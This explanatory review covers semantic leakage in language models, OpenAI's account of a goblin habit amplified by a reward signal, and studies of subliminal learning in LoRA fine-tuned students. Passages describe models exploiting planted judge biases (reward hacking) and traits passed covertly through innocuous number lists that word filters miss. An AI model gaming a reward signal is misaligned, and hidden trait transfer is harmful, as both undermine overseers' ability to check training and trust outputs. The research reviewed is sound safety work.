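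A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it picks one and adds it to the text. Training on a huge collection of text adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that came next in that text more probable. Writers tend to stay on a subject, so a mention of yellow makes yellow things more likely later in the same document. Using that link lowers the model's average prediction error, whether or not the link makes sense in a particular sentence.

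Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that putting a word in the prompt makes it more probable as the next word. They asked five models questions such as what colour mangoes are on the inside, sometimes after a single random word such as "Promotion". The random word became more probable as the answer, though it was still very unlikely. Words from the prompt typically started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and could become 10 to 100 times as probable. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers switched off between 3% and 10% of the attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the position the model is predicting.

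Repeating a word is simpler than leakage, in which the model usually answers with a related word that isn't in the prompt. But in both cases, a word irrelevant to the question can influence the output.

### Measuring leakage

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 test prompts about colours, animals, food, music, jobs and other subjects, and paired each with a control prompt that lacked the irrelevant detail. The control for "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" was "His favorite food is". A separate program measured how close in meaning each answer was to the detail, in this case "koalas". A pair scored 1 if the answer to the test prompt was closer, 0 if the answer to the control was closer, and 0.5 for a tie. The Leak-Rate is the average score as a percentage, and should be about 50% without leakage.

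The researchers tested 13 models from OpenAI's GPT family and Meta's Llama family, all of which newer models have since replaced. Every model scored above 50% on all three similarity measures, with rates from 61% to 86%.

| Model | BERTScore | SentenceBERT | OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.3% | 68.6% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.8% | 61.2% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 70.4% | 85.0% |
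| Llama 3 70B | 71.6% | 68.1% | 75.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 76.3% | 71.2% | 77.3% |

*Leak-Rates of five of the 13 models under three similarity measures, from Gonen and colleagues.*

A Leak-Rate can be higher than the share of answers that the detail shaped. If the detail shaped a share s of the answers and the others fell either way by chance, the rate would be s + (1 − s)/2, so a rate of 75% would mean that the detail shaped half the answers. The rate also doesn't measure how strong the influence was, because a slightly closer answer counts as much as a much closer one.

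As a check on the automatic scores, two English speakers who did not know the study's purpose judged which answer in each pair was more closely related to the detail. Based on their judgements, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B had a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, somewhat below the automatic figures. The annotators agreed fairly well with each other (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well with BERTScore (0.39), so the automatic scores are a better guide to averages than to single answers.

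Leakage also crossed languages. The researchers translated the prompts into Chinese and Hebrew, and made mixed versions that began in one of those languages and ended in English. Human judges put GPT-4o's Leak-Rate between 70.6% and 78.4% in all four settings. When the sentence about koalas was in Chinese and the rest in English, GPT-4o still answered "eucalyptus leaves".

Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, generally leaked more than their base models. Gonen and colleagues suspect that this training favours answers that seem specific, and a leaked detail makes an answer less generic.

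Temperature also affected leakage in the Llama models, which was highest at temperature 0 and generally fell as the temperature rose. This setting controls how the program picks each token from the model's probabilities. At 0, it always picks the most probable token. At 1, it picks each token as often as its probability indicates, and higher settings make unlikely tokens more likely to be picked.

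A simplified example suggests why. Suppose a model's most probable job for a man is teacher, at 5%, and mentioning yellow raises the probability of bus driver from 1% to 6%. The model would then answer bus driver only 6% of the time at temperature 1, but every time at temperature 0, instead of teacher. The GPT models showed no clear trend, but their temperature setting may not have worked as expected, since their answers varied even at 0.

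### Whether larger models leak more

Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, tested four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. She used the original prompts and 720 new ones about colours, and concluded that larger models tend to leak more, though not consistently. On the colour prompts, the BERTScore Leak-Rate was 61% for the smallest model, then 72%, 77% and 73% as size increased. The 3-billion-parameter model scored highest mostly because it repeated the prompt's own words, for example by putting tangerine orange candles on a cake with tangerine orange icing.

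The smallest model often gave the same answer regardless of the detail. The woman in the next sentence saw a tree in the yard whether the house was charcoal black or emerald green. The largest model had her see a "ghostly figure" after the black house and a squirrel after a chestnut brown one. A low Leak-Rate can therefore mean that a model uses little of the context, not that it separates relevant details from irrelevant ones. Smilga argues that leakage is a by-product of learned associations and can make writing richer.

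By contrast, Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025) found in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* that semantic leakage in Llama models without instruction tuning fell from 83% at 1 billion parameters to 69% at 8 billion. Emotional leakage, in which the mood of an irrelevant sentence (such as one about losing keys) carries over into the answer, also generally fell with size.

The kind of context may explain part of the disagreement. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) found that larger models were better at resisting false claims but worse at ignoring random words. They measured how much a word's appearance in the prompt raised its logit, the score a model converts into the probability that the word comes next. When the word came from a false statement about the question, such as one that Munich is the capital of Germany, the increase fell from 9.69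 in a model with 111 million parameters to 2.30 in one with 13 billion. For a random word, it rose from 0.82 to 1.97.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, separated repetition from looser association. They put an opinion on one survey question in the prompt and then asked a different question. The tokens of that opinion became about 50 times as probable on average in the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 28 times as probable in the 32-billion-parameter model. The tokens of a supportive answer to the second question, which was not in the prompt, also became about 6% more probable in the small model and 31% more probable in the large one. If this pattern is general, repetition weakens and association strengthens as models get larger, so the measured effect of size will depend on which of the two a test detects.

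### Words that models were told to hide

In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (May 2026), Holtzman and West tested whether an instruction could stop leakage. They gave each of seven models a secret word, told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The same model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that went with a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

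| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

*How often the reader matched the word to the right story, from Holtzman and West.*

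No story contained its secret word, but when the word was "lighthouse", Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. When the researchers told the models to avoid every association, most of the stories moved so far from the secret word that the reader usually chose the wrong word. Opus 4.6, told to hide "patience", wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives at over ninety. Stories that produce an accuracy well below 50% can still reveal the word, because anyone who knows about the pattern can reverse the reader's answers. For GPT-5.4, that would raise accuracy from 8.8% to about 91%.

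Each model's result comes from about 420 trials, but these trials are not independent. The 15 secret words form only 105 pairs, and the researchers tested each pair four times, once for each combination of target word and story order. The result also held with 15 randomly chosen nouns, on which the four models that had scored highest still scored between 60% and 70%.

Leakage again depended on model size, with no detectable leakage in Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters but 84% in one with 70 billion. The models leaked nothing into short jokes because they tended to tell stock ones. Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words.

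Holtzman and West suggest that a model cannot avoid a word without using information about it, and that this information then influences choices such as the setting of a story. They support this with the finding that telling a model to focus on a decoy word partly redirected the leakage. With Llama 4, accuracy fell to 51% for the real secret and reached 71% for the decoy. They did not examine the models' internal workings, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

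*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a much weaker effect of the same kind. Models told to suppress a concept did not mention it explicitly, but their text was still slightly closer in meaning to the concept than text from prompts that never involved it.

### Whether leakage is a sensible inference

People usually mention things for a reason, and the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners therefore assume speakers are trying to be relevant. Someone who reads that a man likes yellow and then has to name his job may reasonably suppose that the colour matters. On this view, answering "school bus driver" is cooperative, even though the request is odd.

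An experiment by Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1987), in *Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*, shows how strongly this assumption can affect people. They gave 44 German students a description of a man drawn at random from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. It mentioned his caution, his four children and hobbies such as sailing and mathematical puzzles. Students who believed that a psychologist had written the description put the chance that he was an engineer at 76% on average. Those who believed that a computer had picked the sentences at random put it at 40%, much nearer the 30% that the numbers alone implied. (When the researchers presented the task as a statistics problem, the computer's selection had more influence, perhaps because random samples seem trustworthy in statistics.)

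Liking yellow is still a poor reason to conclude that someone drives a school bus. If 1 worker in 500 drives one and liking yellow doubles the odds, which is generous, the chance is only about 1 in 250. But a language model predicts text, and a writer who puts a sentence about liking yellow next to one about the person's job may well have a connection in mind.

### Details about a different person

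In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (October 2026) tested one version of the objection, that the model is building a profile of the person described. They wrote 246 prompts, each in three versions. The first used pronouns, as in "He likes koalas. His favorite food is". The second used one name throughout. The third gave the detail to a different person, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is".

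All nine models tested, eight small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, still had Leak-Rates above 50% in the third version. Four of them leaked more when the prompt involved two people than when it involved one. Henry's fondness for koalas cannot be part of a profile of Michael, so profiling one person does not explain the leakage. However, the Leak-Rate does not measure how strongly a detail influences an answer, so similar rates do not show that the influence was equally strong.

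The study's second experiment, on gender, did measure strength. Chen and colleagues collected 124 things that people associate with women or men, such as cosmetics stores, wrestling and particular jobs. In the direct condition, a person engaged with the thing, such as by shopping at a cosmetics store. In the indirect condition, the person only encountered it, such as by walking past the store. The researchers then asked for the person's likely gender and compared the answers with those for a neutral control, such as "Someone was walking down the street".

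Merely encountering something associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all 124 things, the indirect condition produced a shift towards the stereotype 73% as large as the direct condition did. In the four models with usable next-word probabilities, the odds of a word of the stereotyped gender, such as "she" or "he", rose on average by a factor of about 1.9 in the indirect condition and about 2.2 in the direct one.

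These results are harder to defend as sensible inference. Working as a lumberjack is evidence that someone is a man, but reading a news story about a lumberjack is hardly evidence at all, yet the models' answers shifted almost as much in the second case. Some of the indirect prompts do contain information about gender, though. One set describes someone who saw an online ad for a store, and Ali and colleagues' experiments on Facebook showed that a cosmetics ad can reach an almost entirely female audience. The gender-neutral controls also moved the probabilities slightly towards female words in the indirect condition. This offset largely cancels in the averages over both genders, but it could inflate the figures for things associated with women.

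The different-person condition does not remove the assumption of relevance. Someone who reads about Henry's koalas and then about Michael's food may expect the two sentences to be connected, perhaps as the start of a joke. Telling the model to disregard the detail is a better test of that assumption. When Köprü and colleagues told models to ignore irrelevant information, emotional leakage did not change consistently. In Holtzman and West's study, telling models not to reveal the word lowered the reader's accuracy by 20 to 27 percentage points for three models, but made no difference for Opus 4.6. The assumption of relevance may therefore account for some of the leakage, but not all of it.

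Neither Gonen and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues had people complete the prompts they gave the models. People may also carry irrelevant details into their answers, since seeing one word changes how they respond to related words, an effect called semantic priming. Without a human comparison, the Leak-Rate can show that a detail influenced a model's answer, but not that it influenced the model more than it would have influenced a person.

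## How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

Semantic leakage starts with a detail in the prompt, but a language model can also pick up a habit without one, because its training favoured certain words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit, the growing use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, through several of the models behind ChatGPT.

### Tracing the habit to a reward signal

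OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the words were not yet common enough to worry the company.

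The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, in early 2026, and OpenAI looked at where ChatGPT was mentioning goblins. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message). The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

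The prompt could explain part of this difference, since a request for playfulness encourages whimsical metaphors. But mentions had also increased from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training that taught its models to follow personality instructions. This training used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, a *reward signal* scores them, and the model is adjusted to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

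OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. Comparing within a task matters because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, might lead to both mentions of goblins and high scores for unrelated reasons. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

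This figure is a count of datasets, so it does not measure how strong the preference was. It also does not prove that the signal responded to the words themselves, since outputs with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. A stricter test would replace only the word "goblin" in an output and score it again, but OpenAI does not report one. The effect on training would be similar either way, because outputs containing the word tended to score higher.

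### The loop through training data

A slight preference can have a large effect if training applies it repeatedly. Suppose 2% of a model's answers mention goblins, and a selection process keeps 60% of those answers but only 50% of the others. The odds that a kept answer mentions goblins are 1.2 times the original odds. If the model learns to reproduce the kept answers and the process repeats, 11% of its answers will mention goblins after ten rounds and 44% after twenty.

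OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. The reward signal favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The word becomes more common in the outputs the model produces during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of these outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the answers it is given.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the word.

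The fourth step can pass the habit to a later model that never receives the original reward. If the examples appear without the Nerdy prompt, the later model also learns to use the word in ordinary answers.

OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, the next model, and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI does not report training a comparison model without the examples containing these tics, so how much they contributed to the effect is unknown.

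### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

The reward applied only to outputs produced with the Nerdy prompt. To test whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked the creature words during training with and without that prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

Goblin mentions can grow by the same factor with and without the Nerdy prompt while most still appear in Nerdy responses. For example, if mentions rose from 1% to 10% of answers with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.2% without it, both rates would be ten times as high, but users of other personalities would still rarely see a goblin.

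The habit could have spread beyond the Nerdy personality because of how a language model calculates probabilities. If training raises the logit for "goblin" by 2.3 in every context, the odds of the word become about ten times as high, however unlikely it was before. To keep the habit within the Nerdy personality, training would have to make the increase depend on the prompt. The reward didn't encourage this, because it never scored answers produced without the prompt and so never penalised goblins there. OpenAI has not published an analysis of the model's internal workings that would test this explanation.

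The released models show a less even pattern. According to the newsletter *ChatGPT goblins*, mentions of goblins rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% in the Nerdy personality, 737% in Quirky, 265% in Friendly and 64% in the default, but fell in Efficient and Professional. These figures compare two finished models that may differ in many ways, whereas OpenAI's finding concerns outputs during training. Still, they suggest the habit carried over more strongly to styles that resembled the Nerdy one. A developer who rewards a habit under one prompt therefore has to check for it under others, even those that seem to call for a different style.

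### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 had, despite never having a Nerdy personality, so the behaviour no longer depended on the prompt under which it was first rewarded.

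Employees noticed the model mentioning goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction against it to Codex's system prompt. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the instruction was found in files OpenAI had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the full instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

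Some critics called the repair superficial. That is fair of the instruction, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and works only where a developer includes it. Removing the reward signal and filtering the data, by contrast, address the causes OpenAI identified. But a filter catches only the words someone thought to look for, and the same reward could have favoured phrases that are harder to notice than "goblin".

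The essay *the goblins are the paperclips* objects to treating the episode as a quirky anecdote. It compares the goblins to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a system that is told to maximise paperclips and does so destructively. The episode shows that optimisation can increase something nobody requested, but it is weaker evidence for the rest of Bostrom's argument, because a model can overuse a word without pursuing any goal that involves it.

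OpenAI does not seem to have published comparable counts for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6. In August 2026 users reported a different habit, more frequent swearing, which TechRadar described in *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately*. Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026) reported that the swearing appeared in ordinary conversations and coincided with GPT-5.6 Luna becoming the model for free users. OpenAI had not confirmed a connection. Hi-News.ru suggested that new rules for the model's behaviour might be responsible, which would be a very different cause from that of the goblins.

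### Why the reward favoured creatures

OpenAI's account explains how the habit grew but not why the reward signal favoured creatures. It does not specify whether people or another model assigned the scores, or by what criteria. A plausible guess is that creature metaphors often appear in playful writing, so whoever or whatever scored playfulness came to treat creatures as a sign of it. The reward signal would then have used creatures as a shortcut, much as a classifier can use the colour of the ground to tell cows from camels.

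The models may have favored goblins partly because of the text they learned from, since programmers have long blamed faults on gremlins and similar creatures. OpenAI argues that if the goblins reflected a general internet trend, they would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT instead of clustering in one personality. The blogger andreea, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, finds this argument reasonable but insufficient, because internet culture could have supplied the vocabulary that the reward then amplified. Some readers wondered whether the goblins came from a blog post that nicknamed GPT-5 a "research goblin", but users had apparently noticed them months before that post.

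### What outsiders could find out

OpenAI investigated its own product using training outputs, reward scores and user traffic that outsiders cannot see, so nobody else can check the 76.2% figure or the comparison with and without the Nerdy prompt. Outsiders did confirm that the habit existed. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written just before OpenAI published its account, cites data from Arena, a site where people compare AI models. Arena had plotted the use of "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words by successive GPT models, and it ran GPT-5.5 without any instruction against using them.

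The cause was much harder to find from outside OpenAI. The post collects several guesses, including one by the blogger Scott Alexander that a few human raters had liked goblins and that training had exaggerated their preference. This was close to OpenAI's account, which does not mention such raters. The post's author spent about an hour trying to get GPT-5.5 to mention goblins. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, it answered "giraffe" every time, and it mentioned no goblins in ten answers about fantasy and adventure. The author took this as evidence against the idea that goblins were a by-product of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences determine the reward.

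The tests could not support that conclusion. Naming a creature on request is a different task from choosing a metaphor, and ten answers are too few to detect an uncommon habit. If 1% of answers mentioned goblins, a sample of ten would contain none about 90% of the time.

Researchers had run into the same difficulty with "delve", a word that earlier chatbots overused. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) reports that Juzek and Ward found no evidence that the models' architecture, raw training data or method of choosing words caused the overuse. Their results were consistent with human feedback playing a role but did not settle the question.

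### Experiments that plant a habit

Outsiders can still test parts of OpenAI's explanation by creating a similar habit in a model they control. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers asked a model with 1 billion parameters to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using one particular word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when training stopped after 100 steps. The starting rates are all consistent with a sample of 640 stories, in which 0.16% would be a single story, so the rates for the rarest words are rough.

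Rewarding the model for using one word also changed how often it used others. As "Tuesday" became more common, "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and "river" by 10, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. The researchers think the model was writing a different kind of story so that a weekday would fit. Rewarding "copper", which fits easily into a story set in a forest, had almost no such effect.

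However, training cannot reward a word that the model never produces, and a rare word may take too long to become common. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes eight experiments in which an AI judge had a planted bias towards certain words, formats, tones or self-praise. Models learned to exploit the bias in six experiments, and the researchers suspect that the favoured behaviour was too rare in the other two. In ChatGPT, the Nerdy prompt probably made creature metaphors more common in the outputs that the reward signal scored, which gave training more chances to reinforce them.

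In the study closest to OpenAI's case, *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how a habit spreads between prompts. They fine-tuned small open models on answers that all mentioned goblins, using a different system prompt for each model. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. Qwen3-4B, for example, mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others. When the training prompt was the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where the rate of goblin mentions was 62 percentage points higher than under others.

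This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding, but earlier training may explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues also trained some models to mention goblins first without a system prompt and then with a specific one.

| Goblin training | Mentions under the specific prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
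| No system prompt, then specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

*Share of answers mentioning goblins, averaged over three specific prompts, from Zhao and colleagues.*

Training only under a specific prompt left the rate of mentions under other prompts at 0.4%. When the same step followed the earlier training, it raised that rate from 46.4% to 68.0%. Similarly, once goblins had entered OpenAI's general fine-tuning data, mentions rewarded under the Nerdy prompt may have spread more easily to ordinary answers. The experiment does not reproduce what happened at OpenAI, though, because it used much smaller models and taught the word directly from examples instead of through a reward.

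Zhao and colleagues also found a way to limit the habit's spread to other prompts. While training a model under the helpful-assistant prompt, they penalised any change in the probabilities it gave to words when there was no system prompt. In Qwen3-4B, goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56% to 61%. Because the penalty does not refer to goblins, a developer could apply it without knowing in advance which habit a reward will produce.

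## A liking for wolves learned from lists of numbers

A language model can pick up a preference from training data that never mentions it, so a word search like OpenAI's for "goblin" would not find the source. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model only on those lists. Asked for its favourite animal, the model named the owl 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% afterwards. A copy trained on numbers from a model with no such instruction showed no comparable shift, so fine-tuning on numbers was not in itself the cause.

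Cloud and colleagues called the effect subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues studied it in open models, where researchers can control the fine-tuning and inspect what it changes.

### Ten thousand lists from a model told to love wolves

Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One copy, the teacher, received a system prompt telling it that it loved wolves and thought about them all the time. The researchers asked it to continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550" with more three-digit numbers. They filtered out any answer that had the wrong format or contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and collected 10,000 valid examples for each dataset.

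The researchers fine-tuned a second copy, the student, only to reproduce the teacher's numbers, without ever giving it the prompt about wolves. They then asked it about its favourite animal in 50 wordings, sampled 100 answers to each, and counted the share that contained "wolf". Students trained on wolf numbers often answered "wolverine", which did not count. The researchers usually repeated each experiment with six separately generated datasets, because the strength of the effect varied much more between datasets than between training runs on the same one.

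The lists themselves show little sign of the teacher's preference. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) used a simple classifier to distinguish lists by a teacher told to love pandas from ordinary ones. Its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. A difference too small to identify one list can still add up over 10,000 of them, as weak clues from Facebook Likes do.

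### Fine-tuning through a small added matrix

A language model stores most of what it has learned in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper method that leaves each original matrix W₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, which are all that training adjusts:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and α is a constant that sets the size of the addition. Nief and colleagues set α equal to r, so the factor α/r was always 1. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, LoRA at rank 32 adjusts 256,000, and LoRA at rank 1 adjusts 8,000.

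The rank also limits what the addition, called an adapter, can do. At rank 1, the adapter calculates one weighted sum of the matrix's inputs, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that sum, and adds the result to the matrix's output. At rank 32, it adds 32 such results, each with its own weighted sum and list.

### The same prompt in training and testing

During fine-tuning, each list of numbers normally followed Qwen's default system prompt, which introduces the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. A student trained at rank 32 mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt, but in only 12.9% without it.

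| LoRA rank | Default Qwen prompt | No system prompt | ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% | 16.8% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% | 16.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 15.5% |

*Share of answers mentioning wolves, by the system prompt used in testing, for students fine-tuned with the default Qwen prompt. From Nief and colleagues.*

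With the matching prompt, the effect rose and then fell as the rank increased, and full fine-tuning produced no effect. In the main comparison, the effect was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, while dolphins showed no effect at any rank.

The 12.9% may not be due to the learned link, because the study compares every test prompt with the same baseline of 8.9%, and the original model may mention wolves more often without a system prompt. The ChatGPT prompt probably also has its own effect, since students fine-tuned with no system prompt had similar figures when tested with it.

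Changing the training prompt had an even larger effect. A rank-8 student trained with a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT, instead of the default Qwen prompt, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under the ChatGPT prompt and 0.9% under the Qwen prompt. A developer who tested only the Qwen prompt would have missed the preference. Similarly, small models fine-tuned to mention goblins under one prompt rarely did so under others.

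Nief and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger when the prompt names an entity such as Qwen or Claude. For wolves, a prompt naming Claude produced up to 75.8%, while a paragraph of gibberish produced at most 10.8%. The pattern did not hold for eagles, which reached 46.2% with the gibberish and only 14.9% with Claude.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that adding the same 16 random tokens or emojis to the system prompt in both training and testing made the effect much stronger, even in Llama 3 models that otherwise showed little of it, so a name isn't necessary either.

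### The link at the word "Qwen"

A language model processes every token with the same weight matrices. Researchers can therefore use the fine-tuned version, W₀ + (α/r)BA, at some tokens and the original W₀ at others, and see which tokens matter. Nief and colleagues switched the adapters on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt and recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. When they switched the adapters off at that word and on everywhere else, very little remained. (They caution that this does not rule out some other combination of tokens that would also work, since changes at different tokens can interfere.)

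The adapters that mattered were in the first half of the model's layers, in components called feed-forward networks, which process each token separately. Other research has found that these components add stored facts about a named thing when its name appears. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning used the same mechanism to attach the preference to "Qwen". That word came before every list in the training data, so a change in how the model processed it could influence all the numbers that followed. The same change influences the model's answer when the word comes before a question about animals.

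To test this, they copied the output of these components from a student with the Qwen prompt into the original model with the ChatGPT prompt. The original model then showed the preference, even when they inserted the output at other words. The preference did not appear when they inserted the output at the last token before the answer, which implies that the attention heads must first carry the signal forward from an earlier token.

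Subliminal learning can also happen with an empty system prompt. Training and testing then share no text except the markers that show where each message begins and ends. Switching the adapters on only at those markers reproduced the effect, and fine-tuning without the markers removed it.

### Entangled tokens, divergent tokens and steering vectors

None of this explains why training on numbers can pass on a preference for an animal. Nief and colleagues describe two earlier explanations. In the first, Zur and colleagues proposed that some tokens are entangled. A model calculates the logits for its whole vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers, so it cannot raise one token's logit without affecting others. If raising "owl" also raises "087", a teacher told to love owls will write "087" slightly more often. A student that learns to write "087" more often will also become more likely to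 say "owl".

Entanglement could explain how numbers and animals are linked, but not why the same numbers have no effect after full fine-tuning or why removing the system prompt matters so much. The LoRA experiments also did not change the output layer, where this entanglement is supposed to occur.

Schrodi and colleagues instead looked for divergent tokens, the few places in the lists where the teacher's prompt changes which digit comes next. When they left those tokens out of the training loss, the effect disappeared. This finding fits the newer results more easily because it concerns where the signal is in the data, while the Qwen experiments concern where the student stores it. Nief and colleagues speculate that the best rank for an animal depends on how confident the teacher's and student's predictions are at these tokens, but they have not tested this.

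In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to explain how the lists pass on a preference. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. They found that a prompt about loving cats affected the teacher much as adding one such vector would, and that fine-tuning gave the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the prompt, the teacher's lists passed on almost none of the preference. Undoing the change that fine-tuning had made along the student's vector removed more than half of the student's preference.

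On this account, a single vector changes both the numbers a model writes and the animals it names. The side effects on numbers are specific to each model, so a different model cannot learn the preference from them. In the same study, cat numbers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 raised the cat rate from 2.0% to 67.7% in a copy of that model, but changed it by less than 4 percentage points in Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes.

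An experiment in Hadley and Gultepe (2026), *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, supports the idea that these side effects have no meaning. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the effect 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. The noise should have weakened the effect if the signal consisted of learned associations. For example, a teacher told to love cats might write 9 more often because cats are said to have nine lives.

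The study's results on steering vectors conflict with those of Blank and colleagues, though. Its researchers found these vectors in students only when they had used one, rather than a prompt, to create the teacher. The two teams tested mostly different models and calculated their vectors differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

It is also unclear whether the student learns a liking. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers told either to love or to hate cats. When asked what animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. In this case the numbers seem to have transmitted the subject more than the attitude. But students of teachers told to hate owls or the colour crimson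 rarely named them as favourites.

### In what sense the link is an artifact

Nief and colleagues use "artifact" to mean that the link depends on LoRA, its rank and the prompt. In support of this, Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three open models. The link is not a measurement error, because the students do name wolves far more often.

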